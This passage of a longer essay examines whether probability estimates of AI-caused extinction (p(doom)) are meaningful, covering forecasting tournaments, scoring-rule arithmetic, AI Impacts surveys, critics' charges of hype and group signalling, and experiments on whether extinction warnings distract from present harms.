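A good enough theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a story in which Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroid risk is the one decent real-life parallel. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an asteroid's size with the damage it would do, so they can estimate how often a civilisation-ending one arrives. Nobody has equations like these for technological progress or for governments. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but this wouldn't show whether people could control it. Carlsmith's six premises have the form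 of a deduction, but he had to supply each percentage by judgement.

That leaves only judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with Tetlock among the organisers. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams over several months, and the organisers paid them for persuading others. Because nobody could check the extinction forecasts until 2100, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100.

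| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, which is 48 times as much. Few people changed their minds after months of argument. The organisers' follow-up study found that many disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor read people's reasons, they found no quantitative models. They found speculation that AI might persuade the operators of vital systems, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

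The spread is good evidence that none of these figures is a measurement. But it doesn't show that the forecasters had no evidence, since Ben and Carla also still disagreed widely after seeing the same evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that the forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's. That is harder to reconcile with their view that anyone who uses these figures should prefer the superforecasters', because forecasters trained to combine information and resist bias have beaten subject experts in other fields.

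They also suspect the figures are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, which gives them some reason to fear it will change for the worse. Forecasting overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI, so people with a high p(doom) may be more likely to take up forecasting. Within AI safety, a high p(doom) can become a way to show commitment to the cause. These reasons are plausible, but the scholars offer no measurements to support them.

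### What a government has to explain

People can ignore a tipster who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby, so he doesn't owe them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Such a rule would hurt companies and users who benefit from open models, and they could reasonably ask why they should give those models up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If the government's only answer were "Our experts feel that the risk is about 3%", the people affected would have no reasoning to check.

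This argument is the strongest part of the essay, and it would still apply if the forecasters turned out to be right. But it concerns what a state may do with a probability, so someone can accept it and still tell her colleagues, or the public, that her credence is 10%. She can also defend a restriction without a number, by explaining how a system might escape control and what the rule would do about it. Narayanan and Kapoor would apparently prefer that. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which called the risk of extinction a global priority, but they admire it for being blunt and leaving out percentages. The separate dispute over who bears the burden of proof includes how good the explanation has to be before a government may act.

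Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that percentages help even as a signal of concern. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. In their account, an expert turns a vague fear into a precise-looking number, which gives it unearned authority, and a policymaker then turns the number back into a vague fear.

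### Testing a forecaster's record

A forecaster who can't explain her number could in principle make up for it with a good record. Hickman recommends watching who does well on nearer-term questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a record is almost no evidence of how well a person judges very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. The first might have built that record on everyday questions and still overestimate rare events ten-thousandfold.

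They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is clearly the better forecaster. How many forecasts would each have to make before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score?

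The number of forecasts F and G would need depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability she gave to what happened. If she said 50%, the penalty is 0.69 whether or not the event happened. If she said 1% and the event happened, the penalty is 4.6. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, F and G would need about a hundred million forecasts under this rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

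They reach these figures by comparing F's advantage with the effect of luck. G's minimum, ε, is 0.01. It matters for only one question in a hundred and worsens her score only slightly even there, so F's average advantage per question is around ε² = 0.0001 under the logarithmic score and ε³ = 0.000001 under the Brier score. Luck gives the score on each question a variance of about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed to detect a small advantage grows with the inverse square of that advantage, which gives 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² under the Brier score.

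However, Narayanan and Kapoor gave F and G different questions, so one of them can get ahead by luck, and it takes a vast number of forecasts for that luck to average out. Forecasting contests usually ask everyone the same questions. F and G would then give the same answer, and get the same score, on every question whose true probability is 1% or more. The arithmetic below, which is not in the essay, works out what happens on the remaining questions under the logarithmic score.

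1. Take an event with a true probability *p* below 0.01. If it doesn't happen, F's penalty is smaller than G's by about 0.01 − *p*. If it does happen, F's penalty is larger by ln(0.01/*p*).
2. Weighting these by how often they occur, F's average advantage is about (0.01 − *p*) − *p* ln(0.01/*p*).
3. Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 0.01, this comes to 0.005 − 0.0025 = 0.0025 per question.
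4. The variance of the difference between their penalties is also about 0.0025, so its standard deviation is about 0.05.
5. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when her expected lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation. After *N* questions, that means 0.0025*N* = 1.645 × 0.05 × √*N*, so *N* = (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100.

If every question has a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions are enough. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one question in a hundred has a probability that low, so F and G need about 110,000. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 800 and 80,000, far fewer than a trillion.

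If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she has probably been overestimating. If each event really had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling the overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable", but detecting it would take an unusual contest. Somebody would have to write a thousand questions about unlikely and unrelated events, and real forecasters, unlike F and G, don't know the true probabilities. Existing panels mostly forecast likelier events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey in which the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. People will be able to check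 those forecasts, but the results won't show how well anyone estimates a risk of one in a thousand.

A forecaster who passed the thousand-question test would have shown skill at predicting the kinds of rare events tested, perhaps dam failures and freak election results. The Violet Hour's doubt about whether such skill carries over to superintelligence would remain, and the arithmetic above does not weaken it. Narayanan and Kapoor share this doubt, arguing that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

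They also object to the logarithmic scoring rule. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, so they argue that an uncertain forecaster should choose the high end of her range. Strictly, she should choose the average, as they acknowledge in a note. Suppose she finds 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% equally credible as estimates of a risk. She gets the best expected score by stating their average, about 3.4%, although the middle estimate is only 0.1%. She ought to use the same probability for a bet, so stating it isn't an exaggeration. But a listener who hears "3.4%" won't guess that two of her three estimates were at least 34 times lower.

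### What surveys of AI researchers measure

Surveys of AI researchers seem to offer what a single expert can't, because they count many people's answers. The best known are the four that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. In 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to people quoting the 2022 survey as a finding that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humanity going extinct because it couldn't control AI. She pointed out that only 162 of the 738 participants had answered the question behind that claim.

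Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The number was small because the survey randomly gives each person one of several versions of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part and almost all answered some version. One version asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a comparably lasting and serious loss of human power. Another asked the same about the next 100 years, and the median answer to both was 5%. A third asked how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

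Her answer addresses the complaint about numbers. It also draws attention to the odd fact that the narrower question, about losing control of AI, got an answer twice as high as the broader one. It should have got the lower answer, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment.

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, from answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, heard from about 10% and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question, the median rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concluded that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders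 can't defer to it.

The simplified headline was still in use after Mitchell's criticism. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, gave the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question was broader, so respondents who expected people to survive without power over their future could also have answered 10%. AI Impacts says some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, but nobody knows how much of the 10% refers to extinction.

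Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part. Selection can affect the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to a version of the same question. But AI Impacts writes to everyone it can find who has published in leading venues, doesn't mention risk in the invitation and pays people for their time. Grace also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced the result.

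This answers the charge of bias well, but it helps the critics in another way. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as people who have studied it, the 5% probably doesn't come from study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. A newspaper reader who sees "AI researchers say 10%" is likely to assume the researchers know something she doesn't.

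The respondents may not even hold the credences they report. In the latest survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098, according to Portfolio. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates ought to be close together, and the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

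The organisers of the 2022 tournament found a larger effect in a survey of college graduates that they ran alongside it, according to their report, which titotal quotes. When they asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2%. They then reminded people from the same sample of some unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

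Grace doubts that AI researchers who write "5%" mean something so tiny. Someone who had 0.0001% in mind and felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. Grace adds that the effect has turned up only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give similar or slightly higher figures, but their figures should be lower if reflection made people reduce their estimates. These are fair points about which number to believe. But someone whose answer can move from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million with the format of the question doesn't have a settled credence for the survey to report. As far as Grace's reply shows, nobody has tried the same experiment on AI researchers, so we don't know how many of them are in this position.

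A figure of 10% can also appear without any expert having estimated it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Giving the models more room to reason hardly changed their estimates. The models may have learned the number from text in which people had already repeated it many times. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that human forecasters will do something similar by starting from published medians and adjusting them slightly, so that estimates converge without any new evidence.

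Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' guesses. Grace makes fairly modest claims for hers. She agrees that the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent, but she thinks it worth knowing that the people who build AI aren't confident it is safe, because others had often said that nobody in the field was worried. She told a reporter that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more informative than the exact percentage, according to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*. The surveys support these modest claims, even if many respondents made up their numbers on the spot.

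Some researchers decline to estimate a probability when a survey lets them. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of AI causing extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%, and others considered it low, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A third group answered that people know far too little to make an estimate.

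## Why ethics scholars hear hype or a bid for power

A person who says her p(doom) is 10% is reporting a belief, but she may also be raising money, advertising a product, showing her colleagues that she is one of them, or claiming a say in what governments do. Many ethics scholars object to one of these other purposes as well as to the lack of evidence for the number, and better evidence wouldn't remove the first objection. Critics often make several of these accusations together, although each needs different evidence.

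### From accusation to small talk

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" seems to be in a 2010 comment by Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety write. Tyler argued that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had an incentive to exaggerate the danger of AI because it depended on donations. He suggested that anyone who wanted to know "p(DOOM)" shouldn't ask "a DOOM-mongering organisation, that wants your dollars". Other users voted his comment down to −4. Tyler says he had been using the term since about 2009.

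How it spread from there is unclear. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, used it in a published discussion in late 2021, and may have coined it independently of Tyler's comment. According to Sizzltek, it became prominent in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Hinton and Bengio began to warn about AI. A New Yorker report (2024) opens in the Berkeley apartment of Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys. At gatherings like her dinner parties, people would start a conversation with "What's your p(doom)?"

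### A podcast on AI 2027

On 3 April 2025 a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI systems take over the work of AI research. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story has two endings, and in one the AI kills nearly everyone.

The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna host a podcast that mocks inflated claims about AI. Bender and Hanna (2025) read parts of the scenario aloud in *AGI*, an episode they recorded on 21 April. Its writers had said they were making concrete predictions, and inviting others to disagree in public, to "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". Bender responded, "So this is the whole Less Wrong shtick, right?"

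The writers were offering to be held accountable, one of Karnofsky's reasons for stating probabilities. Bender heard a habit of the writers' community and an attempt to sound rational about what she considered science fiction. Hanna heard a demand for a debate and declined to have one.

When Hanna said earlier that "these numbers are completely made up", she was complaining about people who call themselves Bayesians in general, not about any particular forecast in *AI 2027*. She had clicked through to Alexander's blog and seen that its tagline was Bayes' rule. This is the complaint about missing evidence again, and it would apply equally to a forecaster with no money, connections or ambitions. But the hosts moved easily from it to the writers' links with LessWrong, and later to their intended readers, who Hanna thought included Elon Musk and other allies of President Trump, so a listener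 could take all this as one criticism.

The best parts of the episode were about the forecast itself. *AI 2027* describes an anti-AI protest by 10,000 people in Washington. Hanna, who studies protest, pointed out that this is not a large crowd for the city, where she said 300,000 marched at the height of the Iraq War protests. She added that people protest about jobs and the economy, and the hosts read out a viewer's observation that the word "union" never appears in the scenario. Bender noticed that the fictional president calmly defers to his advisers, although anybody forecasting 2027 in April 2025 knew the president would be Trump. These are good objections, and the hosts could make them only because the scenario is so specific.

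They also read out a prediction that anyone could check within months. The team expected AI agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by the middle of 2025. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 that August, so the forecast was too high. Other forecasts have been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked predictions about AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters expected much less progress than there was on tests such as MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. This record suggests that stating numbers is more than a ritual, because it regularly leaves forecasters open to being proved wrong in public.

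### Do they mean it?

The simplest suspicion is that people who warn of extinction don't believe what they say. Private messages could show this. If an executive told the public the risk was 20% but told her board it was negligible, the dishonesty would be clear without a theory of probability.

AI developers' conduct is harder to interpret. Critics often ask why anyone who believed AI might kill everyone would go on building it. An engineer with that belief can consistently keep her job if she thinks the risk would be higher without her, for example 10% if she stays and 10.1% if someone more careless replaces her. She may be deceiving herself about her usefulness, and her salary gives her a reason to, but she can still be afraid of AI.

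The fear is also much older than the products, so nobody can have invented it to promote ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines brought the "dominance of the machine" nearer. But his warning doesn't show that an executive who repeats it today is sincere.

Some very hostile critics accept that AI safety researchers' fear is sincere. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed, 2023) criticised the growing influence of AI safety. A reader of the paper commented that AI safety researchers were like people who had read *The Lord of the Rings* and worried that Sauron would get his ring back. But after watching their interviews and reading their tweets, the reader concluded that they "actually believe" in the danger, and doubted that they were clever enough to be running a deliberate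 distraction.

### Advertising by alarm

If a company says, sincerely or not, that its next model might overpower humanity, a customer may infer that the current model can handle her accounts, and an investor may infer that the company is ahead of its rivals. Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* (May 2025) presents people who fear AI and people who celebrate it as two sides of the same coin. Both groups talk about an enormously powerful AI that is certain to arrive, and companies are asking investors to pay for that AI.

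Some people who warn about AI companies have financial links to them. In a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast reproduces, Alexander introduced the *AI 2027* team, which included Jonas Vollmer of Macroscopic Ventures. Alexander mentioned, as a sign of forecasting skill, that the firm had invested early in Anthropic, by then worth $60 billion. A sceptic will see the same investment as a conflict of interest. Kokotajlo's record is evidence against a financial motive, since he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting this to cost him his shares.

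Links like these show that somebody could profit from alarm. To test whether alarm helps sell a product, a researcher could describe the same product to two groups of corporate buyers, tell only one group that its makers fear it could lead to human extinction, and compare what each would pay. She could do the same with investors. Internal emails in which a marketing department planned the warnings would be better evidence, at least of intent.

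The closest thing to such a test concerns politics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect the end of the world to their own lives. Concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Extinction therefore looks like a weak slogan for mobilising voters, although it might still impress investors.

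Safety researchers usually reply that no sensible company would advertise like this, because saying that its product could kill everyone gives legislators a good reason to restrict it.

The reply is strong, but it depends on which regulation the warning encourages. A £10 million licence is a small expense for a company with £10 billion in revenue but may bankrupt a start-up, so the larger company might welcome it. Ahmed also worries that the field is too comfortable with self-regulation and voluntary agreements, which cost companies less than laws. A company's lobbying is therefore better evidence of its motives than its warnings are. A company that supports a binding limit on its own largest training runs is offering to give something up. The critics have a much better case against one that warns of extinction and then lobbies only for rules its rivals would struggle to meet.

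Tyler's original complaint was about donations rather than sales, but it raises the same question of how far a motive should discredit a warning. Bayes' rule gives a fairly exact answer. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1:9. An organisation with nothing to gain would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 30% of the time if it weren't. The alarm is three times as likely if the danger is serious, so hearing it moves her odds to 3:9, or 25%. Now suppose the organisation needs donors and would still raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger were serious, but 80% of the time if it weren't. The alarm is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the danger is serious, so hearing it moves her estimate from 10% to about 11%.

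The motive has made the alarm nearly worthless as evidence. But it gives her no reason to go below 10%, because an organisation that would sound the alarm whether or not the danger was real hasn't shown that the danger is unreal. The motive also doesn't affect an argument that she can check for herself. Someone who learns that Carlsmith's employer funded AI safety work should give less weight to his 5% estimate, but has no new reason to doubt his six premises.

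### Showing that you belong

Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton began studying AI safety as a community in the spring of 2022. They read its founding texts, then traced which research, fellowships and institutions its funders paid for, and described what these produced. They borrowed the term "epistemic culture" from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, who uses it for the practices by which a group produces knowledge and passes it on. The full study came out in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls it an ethnography, but by Ahmed's own account, she and her colleagues mostly read documents and traced funding.

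They found closely connected communities held together by four activities. The first is bringing people in through web forums and careers services. A student who has read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, can discuss it with others online and then get advice on working in the field. The other three are forecasting, technical research and competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million, some held at mainstream computer science conferences. More and more newcomers have no attachment to effective altruism, but they pass through institutions that effective altruists have shaped.

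In this account, organisations hire professional forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a benchmark. If the model gets there early, some people in the field take this as a sign that AI is progressing faster than anyone can make it safe, and so as a reason to fund more safety research. That inference is reasonable if they would also treat slower progress as a reason to fund less. To show that the forecasts are a ritual, a critic could look for cases where progress was slower than expected and nobody proposed spending less.

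Ahmed asks whether the result could be an epistemic monoculture, in which one group's ideas crowd out all others. This would matter for p(doom) because agreement is good evidence only when people reach it independently. If 100 researchers say "10%" because they all read Bostrom as students and have discussed him with each other since, their agreement may be worth little more than one careful reader's opinion. If they read him, looked for mistakes and found none, it would be worth considerably more. We can't tell which of these happened from a map of forums and funding. Beliefs that spread through a community can still be true, as with plate tectonics, which geologists also learn to believe through courses, conferences and job interviews.

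In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna works, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping ideologies, which they trace back to 20th-century eugenics, drive the race to build human-level AI. They call these ideologies TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for instance, want to use technology to improve human beings beyond their present limits, while longtermists think that influencing the far future is a moral priority of our time. Gebru and Torres apply the label both to people who promise utopia and to people who warn of extinction, because they think both groups believe a vast technological future is at stake.

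The history helps explain why a p(doom) figure can alarm an ethics scholar before she has considered whether it is accurate. She hears it as part of a larger set of beliefs about which lives matter and who should plan the future. But critics can also use the label in place of an argument. When Hanna remarked that the people around Alexander "all kind of hang together", Bender answered, "They're TESCREALists. We should not be surprised." A listener who doesn't already share her opinion of TESCREALists learns nothing from this about whether the forecast is any good. The label doesn't predict politics very well either, since it covers both companies racing to build superintelligence and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop them.

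Some people in AI safety also suspect that p(doom) has become a sign of group membership. The post *Stop talking about p(doom)* mentions a Twitter joke that giving too low a figure can get you barred from the "EA cuddle pile". It recommends describing the feared events precisely to people who understand probability and using ordinary language with everyone else.

A joke is weak evidence that people adjust their numbers to fit in. Researchers could easily get better evidence by asking the same people for their p(doom) twice, once anonymously and once in front of colleagues. If the public answers were closer together, or consistently higher, people would be giving the number partly to show that they belong to the group. But group loyalty can't fully explain the numbers, because the AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave much the same answers and had no such group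 to fit in with.

### Who speaks for the future

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Hertford College, Oxford, objects to prediction on political grounds. In *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, she compares technology companies' forecasts with those of oracles and astrologers. Kirkus Reviews quotes her claim that "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". According to her college, she argues that predictions obscure who is accountable and take away people's control over their own lives.

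AI ethics scholars often study software that makes predictions about individuals. Suppose a bank's program predicts that a man will default, and the bank refuses him a loan. The bank has used the prediction to decide his future, and because it refused him, nobody can find out whether the prediction was wrong.

P(doom) has a similar problem. If governments act on a researcher's warning about AI and no catastrophe follows, she can say that the warning worked and her critics can say that there was never any danger, but neither can prove it. The man at the bank, however, has no say in the matter. Governments can ignore a researcher who says "10%", and often do, so her estimate gives her power only if officials act on it.

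The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of Véliz's book, questions the book's opening claim that statements about the future are not factual, which the reviewer takes to mean that they are not yet true or false. The reviewer counters that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. If Véliz is right, "AI will kill everyone by 2036" isn't true or false today, but people could still have credences in it, just as they can bet on a race before it starts. Her political argument doesn't need the claim, because a bank's refusal to lend does the same damage whether or not there is already a fact about who would have defaulted.

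She also believes that a healthy democracy needs uncertainty, a theme of *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026). This is a powerful objection to claims that superintelligence is inevitable. It has less force against p(doom), because people who say "10%" are admitting that they don't know what will happen, and they consider survival nine times as likely as extinction.

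The number can still make the future sound more settled than it is. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that people treat p(doom) as a fact of nature, like the Planck constant, when it depends heavily on how people respond to the danger. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 2% if governments agree on strict controls and 20% if they don't, and gives the agreement a 50% chance. Her p(doom) is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. A voter who hears only "11%" doesn't learn that the agreement would cut the risk tenfold, even though the agreement is something she could help bring about. Véliz and this commenter, who are on opposite sides of most of the quarrel, both worry that a prediction can discourage citizens from acting. The safety researcher can fix most of the problem by giving both conditional figures, 2% and 20%.

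To show that these numbers give their authors power, a critic would need to find officials who adopted a rule because of a p(doom) estimate, and people affected by the rule who had no chance to challenge it. Ahmed offers decent evidence that the AI safety community has influence, but not that any percentage produced it. People in the community had long argued that the US government should monitor large amounts of computing power, and in 2023 a White House executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law for national emergencies, to oversee the largest AI models. In her view, the order's language about established harms to workers and minorities was far vaguer. *Epistemic Norms* proposes that the community earn its influence by documenting its work and disclosing the results of attempts to find flaws in it, so that outsiders can check its claims.

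### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Much of the concern about power is about attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, recounts that *Nature* called the warnings fearmongering. If the public can worry about only so much, each headline about extinction might leave less concern for someone denied a job or a benefit by a faulty program.

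Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

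As one would expect, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on people's views of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

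| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
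| Their seriousness | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their seriousness | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the −0.42 effect supports the critics, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the larger third experiment, the effect had the opposite sign and was too small to distinguish from chance. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

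*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. She and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people had read five headlines. They varied the subject of the headlines, not whether a warning came with a percentage, so the results can't show how adding "10%" to "AI could kill us all" changes its effect.

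They also didn't measure money or legislators' time, which are scarcer than concern. A person can worry about biased hiring software and extinction at the same time, but a parliamentary committee with ten hours for AI has to divide them between the two. Ahmed's example was a 2023 proposal that companies should spend up to 30% of their research budgets on AI safety. She feared that companies would then treat discriminatory hiring tools as less urgent. Someone would have to compare the companies' budgets to find out whether she was right, because a survey of newspaper readers can't show that.

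## What a refusal to give a number means, and how safety researchers hear it

When someone declines to give an interviewer her p(doom), AI safety researchers often hear evasion. They assume that everyone has a credence, so she must be hiding hers or have misunderstood the question. Sometimes they are right, but people also decline for reasons unrelated to hiding an estimate.

### The guest who won't answer

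Liron Shapira asks the guests on his podcast, Doom Debates, for their p(doom), and he has complained that more than a third of them either "derail" on an elementary point about Bayesian probability or give a figure he considers crazy, such as 0.1%. He mainly wants to know whether the answer is between 10% and 90%, because he finds that people's views on policy often follow from that. Whether a guest says 30% or 70% matters less to him. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Shapira thought their disagreement became much clearer once Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%.

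In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira went through an interview with Sayash Kapoor point by point and accused him of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". The accusation doesn't fit, because in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor direct readers to Scott Alexander's arguments for giving probabilities to unique events and say they largely agree. Shapira recommends Alexander on the same subject in his show notes. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on these particular probabilities, and explaining again what a credence is doesn't answer that objection.

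Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related complaint about people on his own side. In a comment on Carlsmith's report, he pointed out that Karnofsky had written in 2016 of "at least" a 10% chance that transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Karnofsky gave no upper limit, so readers couldn't tell whether he believed 12% or 60%, and Bensinger thought they would remember the 10%. He worried that effective altruists kept publishing low figures to avoid sounding alarmist. He based his view of what safety researchers privately believed partly on correspondence, and another commenter offered to bet that he was wrong. Carlsmith replied that exaggerating out of caution carries risks too. Still, a safety researcher who has seen allies publish only the low end of their range is likely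 to be suspicious when a stranger gives no number at all.

A person who refuses to give a number also faces no penalty if she turns out to be wrong, because nobody can score the refusal or add it to the kind of track record that Hickman recommends. For example, a columnist who says only that the future is unknowable can repeat the claim next year, whatever happens in the meantime.

Safety researchers add that a government that does nothing about a danger behaves much like one that considers it negligible, whatever its ministers say about uncertainty. But people's actions are a poor guide to how probable they think something is. A minister who thinks there is a 15% chance of disaster might still do nothing because she doubts that any of the available measures would work.

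### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

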